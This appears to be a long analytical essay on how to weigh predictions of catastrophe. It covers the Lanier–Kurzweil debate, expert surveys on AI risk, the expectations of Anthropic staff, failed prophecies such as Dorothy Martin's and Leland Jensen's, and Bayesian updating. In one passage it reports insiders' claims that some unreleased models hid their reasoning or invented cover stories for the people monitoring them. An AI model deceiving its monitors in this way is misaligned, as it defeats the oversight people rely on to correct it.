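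In *One Half an Argument*, published on the website Edge, Kurzweil replied that Lanier had misrepresented him and offered anecdotes and engineering frustrations instead of arguments. He attributed Lanier's view to "engineer's pessimism", a colleague's phrase for how people absorbed in today's difficulties tend to miss where their field is going. As an example, he wrote that biochemists in 1985 doubted anyone could transcribe the human genome in 15 years, because they had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it.

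Annual doubling can explain why forecasts for sequencing the genome were so wrong. If a project sequences one ten-thousandth of the genome in its first year and doubles its output every year, its total after n years is 2ⁿ − 1 times the first year's work. After 13 years it would have sequenced 8,191 ten-thousandths of the genome, and it would finish during the fourteenth year. Someone who expected the first year's pace to continue would have predicted 10,000 years.

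In *Postscript Re* (2000), Lanier suspected that Kurzweil was choosing points that fit the curves he wanted. A pessimist could plot Sputnik, the Apollo missions, the space shuttle and recent failures on Mars, and conclude that space exploration was bound to wind down. Lanier also gave examples of real trends that had stopped, such as the growth in the size of dinosaurs. Kurzweil replied that greater size may or may not help an animal, whereas cheaper computing is always an advantage. This is a good reason to expect people to keep trying to make computing cheaper, but it doesn't guarantee that they will succeed. The genome example is also about quantity, while Lanier was mainly worried about quality.

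### What happened to Lanier's forecast

Lanier predicted that if hardware kept improving for another 20 or 30 years and software stayed mediocre, almost everyone alive would be busy maintaining computers, on what he called "a planet of helpdesks". He also thought that artificial intelligence rested on an intellectual mistake, and joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity from the robots.

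Anthropic reports that the share of projects with activity by AI coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Anthropic was producing more code per person, and when the researchers followed the same employees over time, their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

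Anthropic sells these tools, and their users may overestimate the benefit. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people felt more productive than they were. METR also has tentative evidence that the highest estimates are too high. These doubts are about the size of the gain, and even a small gain from machines that write programs contradicts the forecast that software would stay too poor for the job.

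Lanier's helpdesk forecast, that people would spend their days looking after bad software, has partly come true, but for a reason he didn't foresee. People at Anthropic spend a growing part of their time checking software because it produces more than they can read. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so people now build tools to keep track of the agents.

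Lanier qualified his forecast by writing that he saw no evidence that faster hardware could overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". The methods behind modern AI could count as such achievements, so that sentence may still be true. But an exception for anything unforeseen would have protected almost any forecast about technology from being proved wrong.

The colleagues he criticised were also wrong, at least about timing, since computers did not overwhelm humanity around 2020. He could still have been right that they treated an open question as settled. Later improvements in software don't change whether people in 2000 had good reasons for their belief, which depends on what they knew and how they argued at the time. A community can be right about a technology for poor reasons, so a critic can be right about its reasoning and still be wrong about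 the technology.

### Apocalyptic AI

Lanier used religious words mostly as criticism. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a fuller comparison in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. He argued that popular books by Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others have the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In the older texts, believers feel alienated from a corrupt world and expect a new one, where they will live in purified bodies. In the newer books, the body and its limits take the place of the corrupt world, intelligent machines bring about the new world, and people enter it by copying their minds into computers. Geraci also argued that these promises help researchers win prestige and funding.

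The prediction does resemble prophecy, which may help explain why some people find the subject so absorbing. But the resemblance is hardly evidence for or against such a prediction, since Moravec and Kurzweil could have written the same story whether computers were about to improve rapidly or stop improving.

Geraci's thesis is easier to test as an explanation of why people hold the belief than as a judgment on whether it is true. If the story's appeal sustains the belief, believers should keep it when progress in AI slows, whereas if evidence sustains it, their credence should fall. The thesis also applies better to hopes of immortality than to fear of extinction alone, because people who only fear extinction don't expect a new body or a new world.

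### What experts know and what they disagree about

Beliefs about AI still cluster, among sceptics as well as worriers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10 percent of the 1,090 people emailed. About two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale of 1 to 5.

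The respondents' answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. Safety researchers rated the statement "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" 1.57 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Even so, 77 percent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

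Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. 21 percent knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew it better tended to agree less that others overstate the risk, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent (0.23 squared) of the variation in the answers.

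The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew it well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Or belonging to the safety community could make people both more worried and more familiar with the research. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, but they were much more worried than the other participants and more familiar with these ideas, so they could have produced a good part of the correlation between familiarity and worry. Most of them came from the fellowship programme that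 supported Field's study.

In an experiment within the survey, participants read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. Their opinions barely changed. If sceptics disagreed only because they had never met the arguments, reading one should have changed their opinions at least a little. But the texts were short and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The most worried participants were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so ignorance may not be confined to sceptics.

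In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. The models separated guests' conclusions about AI from the premises behind them, and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. The study then paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and looked for the "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others.

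| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The expected share is what each type of premise would contribute if people disagreed about every type equally often. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

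This is encouraging because researchers can test causal claims and check forecasts against what happens, whereas a dispute about values might never end. But the sample is limited to people one podcast host chose to interview, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers hold their views. A guest may give a technical reason for a belief they first got from friends or a job.

Their catalogue of arguments also shows why it is a mistake to judge a view by how many people hold it. Twenty-two speakers relied on only two main arguments between them. Twelve argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, and ten that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future.

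### Better information or a biased sample

In August 2026, researchers asked Anthropic's staff and the American public what they expected from AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

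Park (2026) describes the method in more detail in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the research. The public sample was 10,980 people from an online panel, weighted to match the population, and the staff sample was 1,334 people from an internal poll. Depending on the question, 12 to 21 percent of the public answered "don't know", and the researchers excluded those answers. Staff didn't have that option but could skip questions. These differences could shift the results somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 52 percentage points.

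Selection could explain why staff at AI companies expect AI to transform the world. People who expect this have more reason to work there, and their shares and sense of purpose then give them reasons to keep expecting it. Information could also explain it, because the staff use AI more intensively than the public and may know about models the public has never seen. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of the staff and 26 percent of US adults said that AI cuts the time a task takes them to a quarter or less.

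The information explanation can still hold even though the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, because someone who has watched several generations of a model improve can reasonably make a different forecast from someone who has seen only the latest one. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the staff differ mainly in expecting AI to improve faster, and don't seem to have an unusual theory of the economy, at least on this point.

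Later events supported the staff's forecast. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but a proof of this importance is much more likely if the staff were right about AI's progress than if most of the public were. Selection may well have brought optimists about AI's abilities into the company, but in this case they forecast better than most of the public.

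This evidence supports a belief in transformation, but it is not enough to support a belief in catastrophe. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models, which have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of these models apparently hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them.

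Selection at hiring can't easily explain why employees changed their minds while working at the company. If the belief responds to evidence, we would expect views to change after alarming tests. However, Mills doesn't measure how many employees changed their minds, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. Some of the two dozen insiders may also be describing the same tests, so their warnings may not all be independent. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models.

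People close to the technology aren't uniformly gloomy. In 2024 surveys by the Pew Research Center, AI experts were far more positive than the public about AI's potential, including its effect on jobs. Their optimism may reflect their knowledge, or the fact that their own jobs depended on AI.

### Weighing a statement against the speaker's interests

Everyone in the argument over AI risk has something to gain. Companies profit if customers think AI is both powerful and safe. Safety researchers and their funders would matter less if the danger turned out to be small. Critics on either side can win readers by telling them what they already suspect. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company may slow down or hold back even when doing so is costly.

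The interests of executives and safety campaigners affect how strongly their statements count as evidence. Suppose an executive would call a system safe 90 percent of the time if it were safe and 60 percent of the time if it were dangerous, and would otherwise call it dangerous. Hearing "safe" multiplies the odds of safety by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Hearing "dangerous" multiplies the odds of danger by 0.4/0.1, or 4, because the executive had a reason not to say it. If a safety campaigner is equally biased in the opposite direction, their admission that a system is safer than expected should move a listener more than another warning would.

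It is often hard to tell whether a person's interests make their warning more or less credible. An Anthropic employee who warns about the company's models may reduce the value of their own shares, which makes the warning more credible, but may also gain respect from colleagues who joined because they feared AI, which makes it less credible. A listener who can't tell which motive is stronger will learn more by asking what the employee saw the model do.

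## What happens to the belief when the date passes

When a predicted date passes and nothing happens, believers and sceptics get the same unusually clear evidence against the prediction. The failure of an event to happen when predicted is called disconfirmation. It should lower everyone's confidence in the prediction, but the best-known study of the subject reported that it made believers more committed.

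### Dorothy Martin's flood

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said extraterrestrials were sending her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Three social psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. They published their account in 1956 as *When Prophecy Fails*.

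According to the three psychologists, the group had done little to recruit anyone and turned away most reporters before the date. On the last night the members removed all the metal from their clothes, practised a password and waited for a saucer that never came. Early the next morning Martin wrote down a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The members then contacted the press and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve in case the aliens arrived late. Festinger and his colleagues concluded that committed believers respond to a failed prediction by believing more firmly and recruiting harder. They suggested that early Christianity might have spread this way after the crucifixion.

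Festinger's theory explains this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two thoughts that conflict, such as "I gave up my job because the flood was coming" and "there was no flood". Dropping the belief would remove the conflict, but only if the believer can bear to admit that they lost the job for nothing. Otherwise they can explain the failure away and look for other people who will agree with them. The theory predicts that conviction and recruiting will both increase after a failed prophecy if five conditions hold, which Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins (1983), in *When The Bombs Drop*, set out:

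1. Members hold the belief with deep conviction, and it affects what they do.
2. They have made commitments to it that are hard to undo.
3. The prediction is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. Undeniable evidence refutes it.
5. Members have the support of other believers.

### What the researchers' notes show

Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, argues in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) that the book's central claims are false. Kelly compared the book with UFO magazines of the 1950s and with Festinger's own papers, some of which were only recently opened to readers.

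The group had been recruiting for months. Messages that Martin wrote down in the spring of 1954 told her to spread the news. The psychologists wrote that apparently nobody published Charles Laughead's first letter about the flood, but a magazine called *Roundhouse* printed it in September. A second letter followed in October, and the group planned a book. In his own notes for 18 December, Riecken recorded "a great deal of proselytizing". The psychologists also classified similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prediction to a caller selling cemetery plots, and the psychologists included this in a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, after a saucer had failed to arrive for an earlier appointment, an Air Force sergeant heard a lecture of about an hour and a half, and the psychologists counted this as energetic recruiting.

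The group also broke up soon after the date. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Her later followers published 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which describes or defends the flood prediction or the message that cancelled it. Lillian Laughead had a receptive audience when she wrote an article for an occult magazine in February 1955, but she wrote about alien footprints and left out the flood.

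Kelly's most damaging evidence concerns what the researchers did. Martin believed Riecken had a high spiritual rank and called him "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out of the house. Charles Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help, and Laughead gave a speech about his own sacrifices, saying "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and announced his doubts had gone. Festinger's notes record that Martin brightened and started writing, and the result was the message that God had spared the world. Laughead's speech and Martin's message, two of the most striking signs of persistent belief, therefore came after a researcher they revered had asked for reassurance.

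Another observer, Liz Williams, pretended to receive messages from extraterrestrials. When a psychologist came to check on the welfare of the Laugheads' children, Williams revealed that she was a researcher and told the psychologist to stop the investigation. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that the authors and their observers made up about a third of the group.

This evidence settles whether the group recruited before the date, and it makes the night of 20 December nearly useless as a test of what believers do when left alone. It is less clear how completely Martin and the Laugheads gave up their belief. Kelly says that Martin recanted, but The Debrief finds her statements more nuanced than an admission of error. Charles Laughead told the same magazine that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". He may have been abandoning the prophecy or saying that it had come true invisibly.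 An article in Discover said that Martin seemed unfazed, but found little evidence that the others kept believing for more than a few days.

The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. But Kelly points out in the paper that Festinger and his co-authors judged earlier movements by their specific prophecies and didn't expect a failed date to refute Christianity or Judaism, so belief in UFOs in general shouldn't count either. Kelly is right about what the study needed to show, but someone who drops a date and goes on trusting similar sources is likely to accept another. In May 1955 the Laugheads were waiting for a saucer again, on the word of a different psychic.

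### What is left of the theory

Gulyas also thinks that flaws in one study weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly supposes. Stone (2009), in *Prophecy and Dissonance*, had already objected that scholars were treating the claim about recruiting as the whole of Festinger's work on prophecy. Believers might reduce their dissonance by inventing explanations, without ever trying to convert anyone.

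The theory's main support came from laboratory experiments in any case. In one that Festinger published with Merrill Carlsmith in 1959, students spent an hour on a dull task, and the researchers then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that it was enjoyable. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was reason enough to lie, while a student who lied for $1 could feel more comfortable by deciding that the task hadn't been so bad.

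Later tests have given the theory less support. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported repeating a related experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Some participants wrote an essay against their own opinion after the researchers stressed that they were free to refuse, and others wrote one without that choice. The theory predicts that people who chose freely will change their opinion more, but the two groups didn't differ significantly. Both groups did end up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote about something neutral, so writing the essay may have had some effect, whatever the reason. Psychologists would therefore have reason to doubt the laboratory evidence even if *When Prophecy Fails* were accurate. A small change of opinion after writing an essay is also weak evidence about whether a person can go on expecting a flood that didn't come.

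### Other groups whose dates passed

Later researchers mostly failed to find the increase in recruiting that Festinger described. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden (1962) studied a Pentecostal group, 135 of whom went into fallout shelters to await a nuclear attack. Of these, 103 stayed for 42 days. They came out saying that God had been testing their faith, and they made no effort to convert anyone, although reporters gave them plenty of opportunities. Joseph Zygmunt (1970) found that Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after failed predictions, and Richard Singelenberg (1989) found the same among Dutch Witnesses after 1975, when many had expected the end.

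The closest test came in Missoula, Montana. Leland Jensen, a chiropractor who led a small sect that the mainstream Baha'i Faith disowns, predicted that a nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. About 150 people in four states planned to take cover in shelters they had built at great expense, and some had moved nearly 2,000 miles to be near him. Balch and colleagues, who waited in the shelters with the members, judged that the sect met all five of Festinger's conditions.

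Nothing happened at 5:55, and almost nobody mentioned it. That evening a group from one shelter went out to a restaurant and ate mostly in silence. Jensen moved the date to 7 May and then to 22 or 23 May. On 16 May he told his followers to teach the faith as never before and brought a box of his books to hand out, but nobody took one. About 80 people had attended the sect's feast on the eve of the predicted war, 36 came on 16 May, and 11 came on 27 September.

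Most of the absent members in Missoula still believed in Jensen, though. After six months, Balch and colleagues could find only four there who no longer believed he was a figure promised in the Bible. Nearly everyone outside Montana had stopped believing this. The researchers suggest that morale suffered because Jensen's followers were isolated from one another. They were scattered, with no plan for staying in touch, whereas Martin's followers were together in one house when the date passed and the Pentecostals' shelters had an intercom, so their leaders could explain the failure within hours. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three groups, and Riecken's behaviour makes one of them a poor example. The researchers also distrusted Hardyck and Braden's interviews, which took place after the event, because Jensen's followers often remembered their own reactions differently from how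 observers had recorded them.

### How often do groups survive?

Two influential reviews concluded that religious groups usually outlive a failed prophecy. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, argues that the date matters less than outsiders think, because a prediction is one part of a much larger set of beliefs and friendships. Members typically decide that the predicted event happened on a spiritual level.

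William Miller, an American student of the Bible, calculated that Christ would return in 1843 and then moved the date to 1844. After the last failure he told his followers, "I confess my error". Some of them set new dates, and fewer people accepted each one. Others adopted Hiram Edson's conclusion that on 22 October 1844 Christ had moved into an inner room of a temple in heaven instead of coming to earth. This became a teaching of the Seventh-day Adventists, who now number in the millions. Edson's version keeps Miller's date, but no observation on earth could confirm or refute it.

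In a 1999 review, Lorne Dawson agreed that many groups survive but doubted that they usually did so by recruiting. Kelly disputes both reviews in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), arguing that the literature suffers from survivorship bias because scholars know more about the groups that lasted. Suppose 100 groups predict the end of the world, 80 break up when it doesn't come, and 20 survive. If historians hear about 18 of the survivors but only 8 of the groups that broke up, they will find that 69 percent of the 26 groups they know about survived, when the true figure for all 100 is 20 percent.

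Some cases were also wrong. Kelly reports that of five groups Melton offered as survivors, two fell apart immediately, one lost a large share of its members, and the fate of another can't be verified. Dawson counted a Canadian group as a survivor although his own source said that it no longer existed. Kelly concludes that the most common outcome in the published cases is that the group ends. He adds that groups relying on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better than those relying on one person's revelations. That makes sense, since Miller's followers could go on being Christians, whereas Martin's had little in common besides her revelations.

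The best protection against survivorship bias is to choose a group before its date arrives. Festinger did this with Martin's group, which dissolved, and Balch did it with Jensen's, which shrank but was still meeting in the 1990s. Two cases are far too few to estimate a survival rate, and counting Jensen's sect as a survivor means ignoring the branches that disappeared.

### Evaporative cooling

Yudkowsky used Martin's group in a 2007 essay to illustrate the "evaporative cooling of group beliefs". When the fastest molecules escape from a liquid, the remaining liquid is cooler. Yudkowsky suggested that after a failed prophecy, the members with the most doubts likewise leave, and without them to restrain the others, the group becomes smaller and more extreme.

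A group can look more certain after a prophecy fails, even though every member has rightly become less confident, because the members with the most doubt leave. Suppose that in a group of 100, 40 members have a credence of 0.9 in the prophecy and 60 have a credence of 0.5, so the average is 0.66. When the date passes, the 40 drop to 0.8, and the 60 drop to 0.3 and leave. The average among those who remain is now 0.8.

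There is good evidence that doubters leave, but much less that a more extreme core remains. Several of Martin's less committed followers went home before the night was over, and the friends and relatives who had attended Jensen's feasts out of curiosity never came back. But Martin's inner circle dispersed along with everyone else, and three of the four people in Missoula who stopped believing in Jensen had been central figures. Those who stayed took their shelters apart and stopped saying "when the bombs drop", which they had once said all the time.

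A second study, *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997), followed the sect for much longer and counted twenty predicted dates between 1980 and 1995. For the second date, in 1986, Jensen expected Halley's comet to break up and bombard the earth. Members made hardly any preparations, and they went to work the following morning. In the 1990s the people who had lived through the earlier failures took new dates least seriously, and the few who stored survival gear were newer members. By 1996 the researchers could find only one person who still put much emphasis on the predictions. Jensen's group therefore doesn't show evaporative cooling, since the members who stayed became less fervent with every failure, and Martin's group can no longer serve as the example. Evaporative cooling may well occur in other groups, particularly where doubters leave because of a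 quarrel over doctrine.

The leaders reacted differently. Jensen and his deputy Neal Chase, who made eighteen of the twenty predictions, responded to each failure with press releases and renewed calls for recruits, much as dissonance theory predicts. Balch and colleagues collected seven kinds of explanation from them. The leaders said that the event had come true spiritually, that another event had fulfilled the prediction, or that they had miscalculated. They also said that they had made a prediction and not a prophecy, that they had a duty to warn people even if they were unsure, that God had granted a reprieve, or that he had been testing them.

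Chase, for instance, predicted that a nuclear bomb would destroy New York on 29 November 1992. On 26 February 1993 terrorists set off an ordinary bomb at the World Trade Center, and Chase found a verse in the Book of Daniel about lives prolonged "for a season and a time". He reasoned that a season is three months and claimed to have predicted the attack to the second, although it came a few days short of three months after his date. After several more failed predictions, he announced that the sect had a perfect record. Jensen and Chase had far more to lose than their followers, since Jensen had written that a religion unable to name the day and hour lacked divine guidance.

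### Experts who miss

Political experts give some of the same explanations. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 professionals over about twenty years. Events that they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 percent of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain or nearly certain didn't happen. When Tetlock asked about failed forecasts, experts often defended the thinking behind them. Three of the defences he catalogued matter most for predictions of catastrophe:

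- **Right but early.** Someone who had expected Canada to break apart could say that Quebec would still leave eventually.
- **It almost happened.** The same person could point to Quebec's 1995 referendum, in which the vote against independence won by about one percentage point. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power argued that the plotters of the August 1991 coup nearly succeeded.
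- **The conditions weren't met.** A forecaster who had promised that radical economic reform would bring growth could reply that the government never carried out the reforms properly.

Any of these defences may be true. The referendum was close, and a credence of 0.4 in independence was reasonable. Tetlock's evidence of bias is that experts used the defences selectively. They readily said that a failed forecast had almost been right, but seldom said that a successful one had almost been wrong.

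Tetlock also tested how much experts changed their beliefs. Before the event, he asked them how likely each outcome was if their own view of the situation was correct, and how likely if a rival view was correct, which in effect gave him their likelihood ratios in advance. Afterwards he asked again how confident they were. Those who had been wrong typically lowered their confidence by less than their earlier answers required. The shortfall was largest among the experts he called hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and smaller among the foxes, who draw on many. These experts protected their beliefs without belonging to a sect, though few kept them completely fixed.

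### Paul Ehrlich's famines and metals

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, made unusually clear predictions. He opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over, and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any new emergency programmes. Famines did occur in that decade, including in Bangladesh and Cambodia, but they killed millions of people, not hundreds of millions. Farmers in Asia were already planting new varieties of wheat and rice with much higher yields, and the world's food supply grew faster than its population.

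Ehrlich could reasonably say that he hadn't foreseen how well the new crops would do. But he had written that no action could prevent the famines, so he couldn't claim that people had prevented them by acting in time.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought that human ingenuity makes resources cheaper in the long run, challenged people who disagreed to bet on the price of any raw materials they liked. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, accepted. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bet on $200 worth of each. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in total ten years later, after adjustment for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's group would pay him.

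By September 1990 the world had over 800 million more people, and all five metals had become cheaper. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, which means the basket now cost about $424.

Simon's win was weaker evidence about scarcity than his admirers often suppose. Metal prices were high in 1980, and tin fell steeply after an international agreement to support its price collapsed in 1985. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski found in *Luck or Skill?* (2010) that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in most other ten-year periods since 1900. Nobody ran out of these metals in those periods, so ten years of prices are a poor measure of whether the world is running short, whichever man wins. The famines Ehrlich predicted did not happen, and that was much stronger evidence against his view than losing the bet.

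Ehrlich said afterwards that metals were of marginal importance. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature, carbon dioxide and cropland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. Each man was willing to bet only on measures he expected to favour him. Temperature and carbon dioxide did go on rising, which was real evidence for some of Ehrlich's later worries but didn't make his earlier prediction of mass starvation in the 1970s any more accurate.

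In 2009 Paul Ehrlich and Anne Ehrlich, who had worked on *The Population Bomb* with him, wrote that perhaps the book's most serious flaw was that it had been much too optimistic about the future. New dangers may lead a person to expect a worse outcome even after a failed forecast, and the Ehrlichs listed several. But they gave no sign that the failure had made them less confident in their general outlook. If the predicted famines would have raised their confidence that population growth was leading to collapse, the absence of famines should have lowered it.

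### Beliefs without a date

A belief is easier to keep if no one test can settle it. After 1844 many of Miller's followers went back to expecting Christ at an unknown time. Other forecasters predict disaster unless people change. If people do change, nobody can be sure what would have happened otherwise.

Not every such belief is an evasion. The warning about the ozone layer was conditional and correct, and geologists can't put a date on the next large earthquake. Evidence can still count for or against an undated belief if the belief implies some level of risk in each year. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 10 percent a year and another puts it at 1 percent. The probability of ten years without a disaster is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, if the first forecaster is right, and 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90, if the second is. After ten such years, the odds in favour of the first view fall to about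 0.39 times what they were.

The Jehovah's Witnesses have dated the end of the world only loosely. In Christianity Today's *Do Jehovah's Witnesses Still Hold to Their 1984 Doomsday Deadline?* (1984), an official of the organisation said that the world would end before the generation alive in 1914 had died, but not necessarily in 1984, because a generation could last longer than 70 years. A lifelong Witness told the magazine that some people who might have left were staying in case the prediction was right. The youngest members of the 1914 generation would now be about 112, and the organisation has since broadened its definition of "generation". Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, objects to calling this failed prediction because, he argues, the organisation doesn't understand prophecy that way. He also traces how it has changed its calculations of the last days.

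Correcting a calculation can be honest, and forecasters of advanced AI also revise their dates. Readers can't tell from the new date alone whether a forecaster has learned anything. It helps to check whether the forecaster has also changed the probability they give to the event ever happening.

Suppose Tomas puts numbers on his solar storm prediction. He gives a credence of 0.5 that a storm will one day end industrial civilisation, and he thinks that if one is coming, there is a 0.8 probability that it will come before 2045. Then 2045 arrives without the storm. The probability of this was 0.2 if he was right about the storm and 1 if he was wrong, so his odds fall from 1:1 to 0.2:1 and his credence to about 0.17. He can honestly name 2065 as the new date, provided he also admits that the storm is now much less likely to come at all.

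He could keep a higher credence if he had found a specific mistake in his timing, such as a faulty record of past storms, that would have been a mistake even if the storm had come. If he has found no such mistake and still says 0.5, he has changed the date and ignored the evidence. If he lowers his credence to 0.17, gives the new date the same 80 percent, and 2065 also passes without the storm, he should lower it again to about 0.04.

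## Whether the long record of failed doomsdays counts against a new warning

When a predicted date passes without catastrophe, the person who made the prediction should become less confident in it. Sceptics often go further and count old failures against new warnings by other people. They argue that people have predicted the end of the world for two thousand years and it has never come. People also find these stories gripping, so they would keep telling them even if the world were safe. Sceptics conclude that a new prediction deserves very little credence, however clever the person who makes it.

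*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) applies this argument to AI. Thelot cites a list of more than 200 predicted dates and finds that prophecies and warnings about superintelligence share a plot, in which a corrupt world passes through ordeal and danger to rescue and paradise. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". The failed dates are a better argument than the shared plot because they at least show how predictions turned out.

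### People who enjoy doom and people who act on it

The philosopher Levy, in *Dreaming of the End of the World*, accepts part of the argument. If people are fascinated by the apocalypse, they may find a prediction of it more convincing than the evidence justifies, so some discount is reasonable. But Levy doubts that most people who repeat such predictions believe them. Many viewers of a television series about ancient aliens get absorbed in it as a kind of make-believe. They accept obviously weak evidence and do nothing about the claims beyond posting online.

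Levy sees the same pattern in a 2012 poll in which about one person in seven worldwide thought the end was near. Yet few of them seem to have taken out large loans they expected never to repay. Climate scientists who predict catastrophe, by contrast, gather evidence under hostile scrutiny from well-funded opponents, and some are anxious about the future or decide not to have children. In 2024, Levy thought it was probably too soon to say whether experts who fear AI were also true believers responding to good evidence.

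Doomsday forecasters' failure to take out loans is weaker evidence that they doubt their own forecasts than it looks. Someone who expects the world to end in their lifetime would still have to repay the bank next year. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe may take it very seriously and still save for retirement, because they see a 90 percent chance of needing the money.

Making a sacrifice for a belief also shows only that a person is sincere. Leland Jensen's followers built expensive shelters for a war that didn't come. Levy replies that only a tiny minority of believers ever make such sacrifices. Thousands joined William Miller's movement, but there are only a few, largely anecdotal reports of members abandoning their businesses. Levy's point supports a warning when many experts with different backgrounds make sacrifices, but it gives little support when the sacrifices come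 from a small community that people join because they are already committed. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a reason to think that Coxon's warning was sincere, but it isn't evidence about what a superintelligent machine would do.

The more useful half of Levy's test is whether a claim has withstood scrutiny from opponents with money and a motive to find mistakes. They will probably find a serious mistake if it exists, so a claim that survives is more likely to be true. Levy also points out that sceptics exaggerate the record of expert failure. Paul Ehrlich convinced relatively few experts, and most scientific papers on future climate in the 1970s predicted warming, although people now remember the decade for its fear of a new ice age.

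### Starting from 2 percent

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 2 percent chance that some new technology will cause a catastrophe this century, and then learns that many people are warning about it. If people would produce such warnings 95 percent of the time whether or not the danger is real, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the reader's estimate stays at 2 percent.

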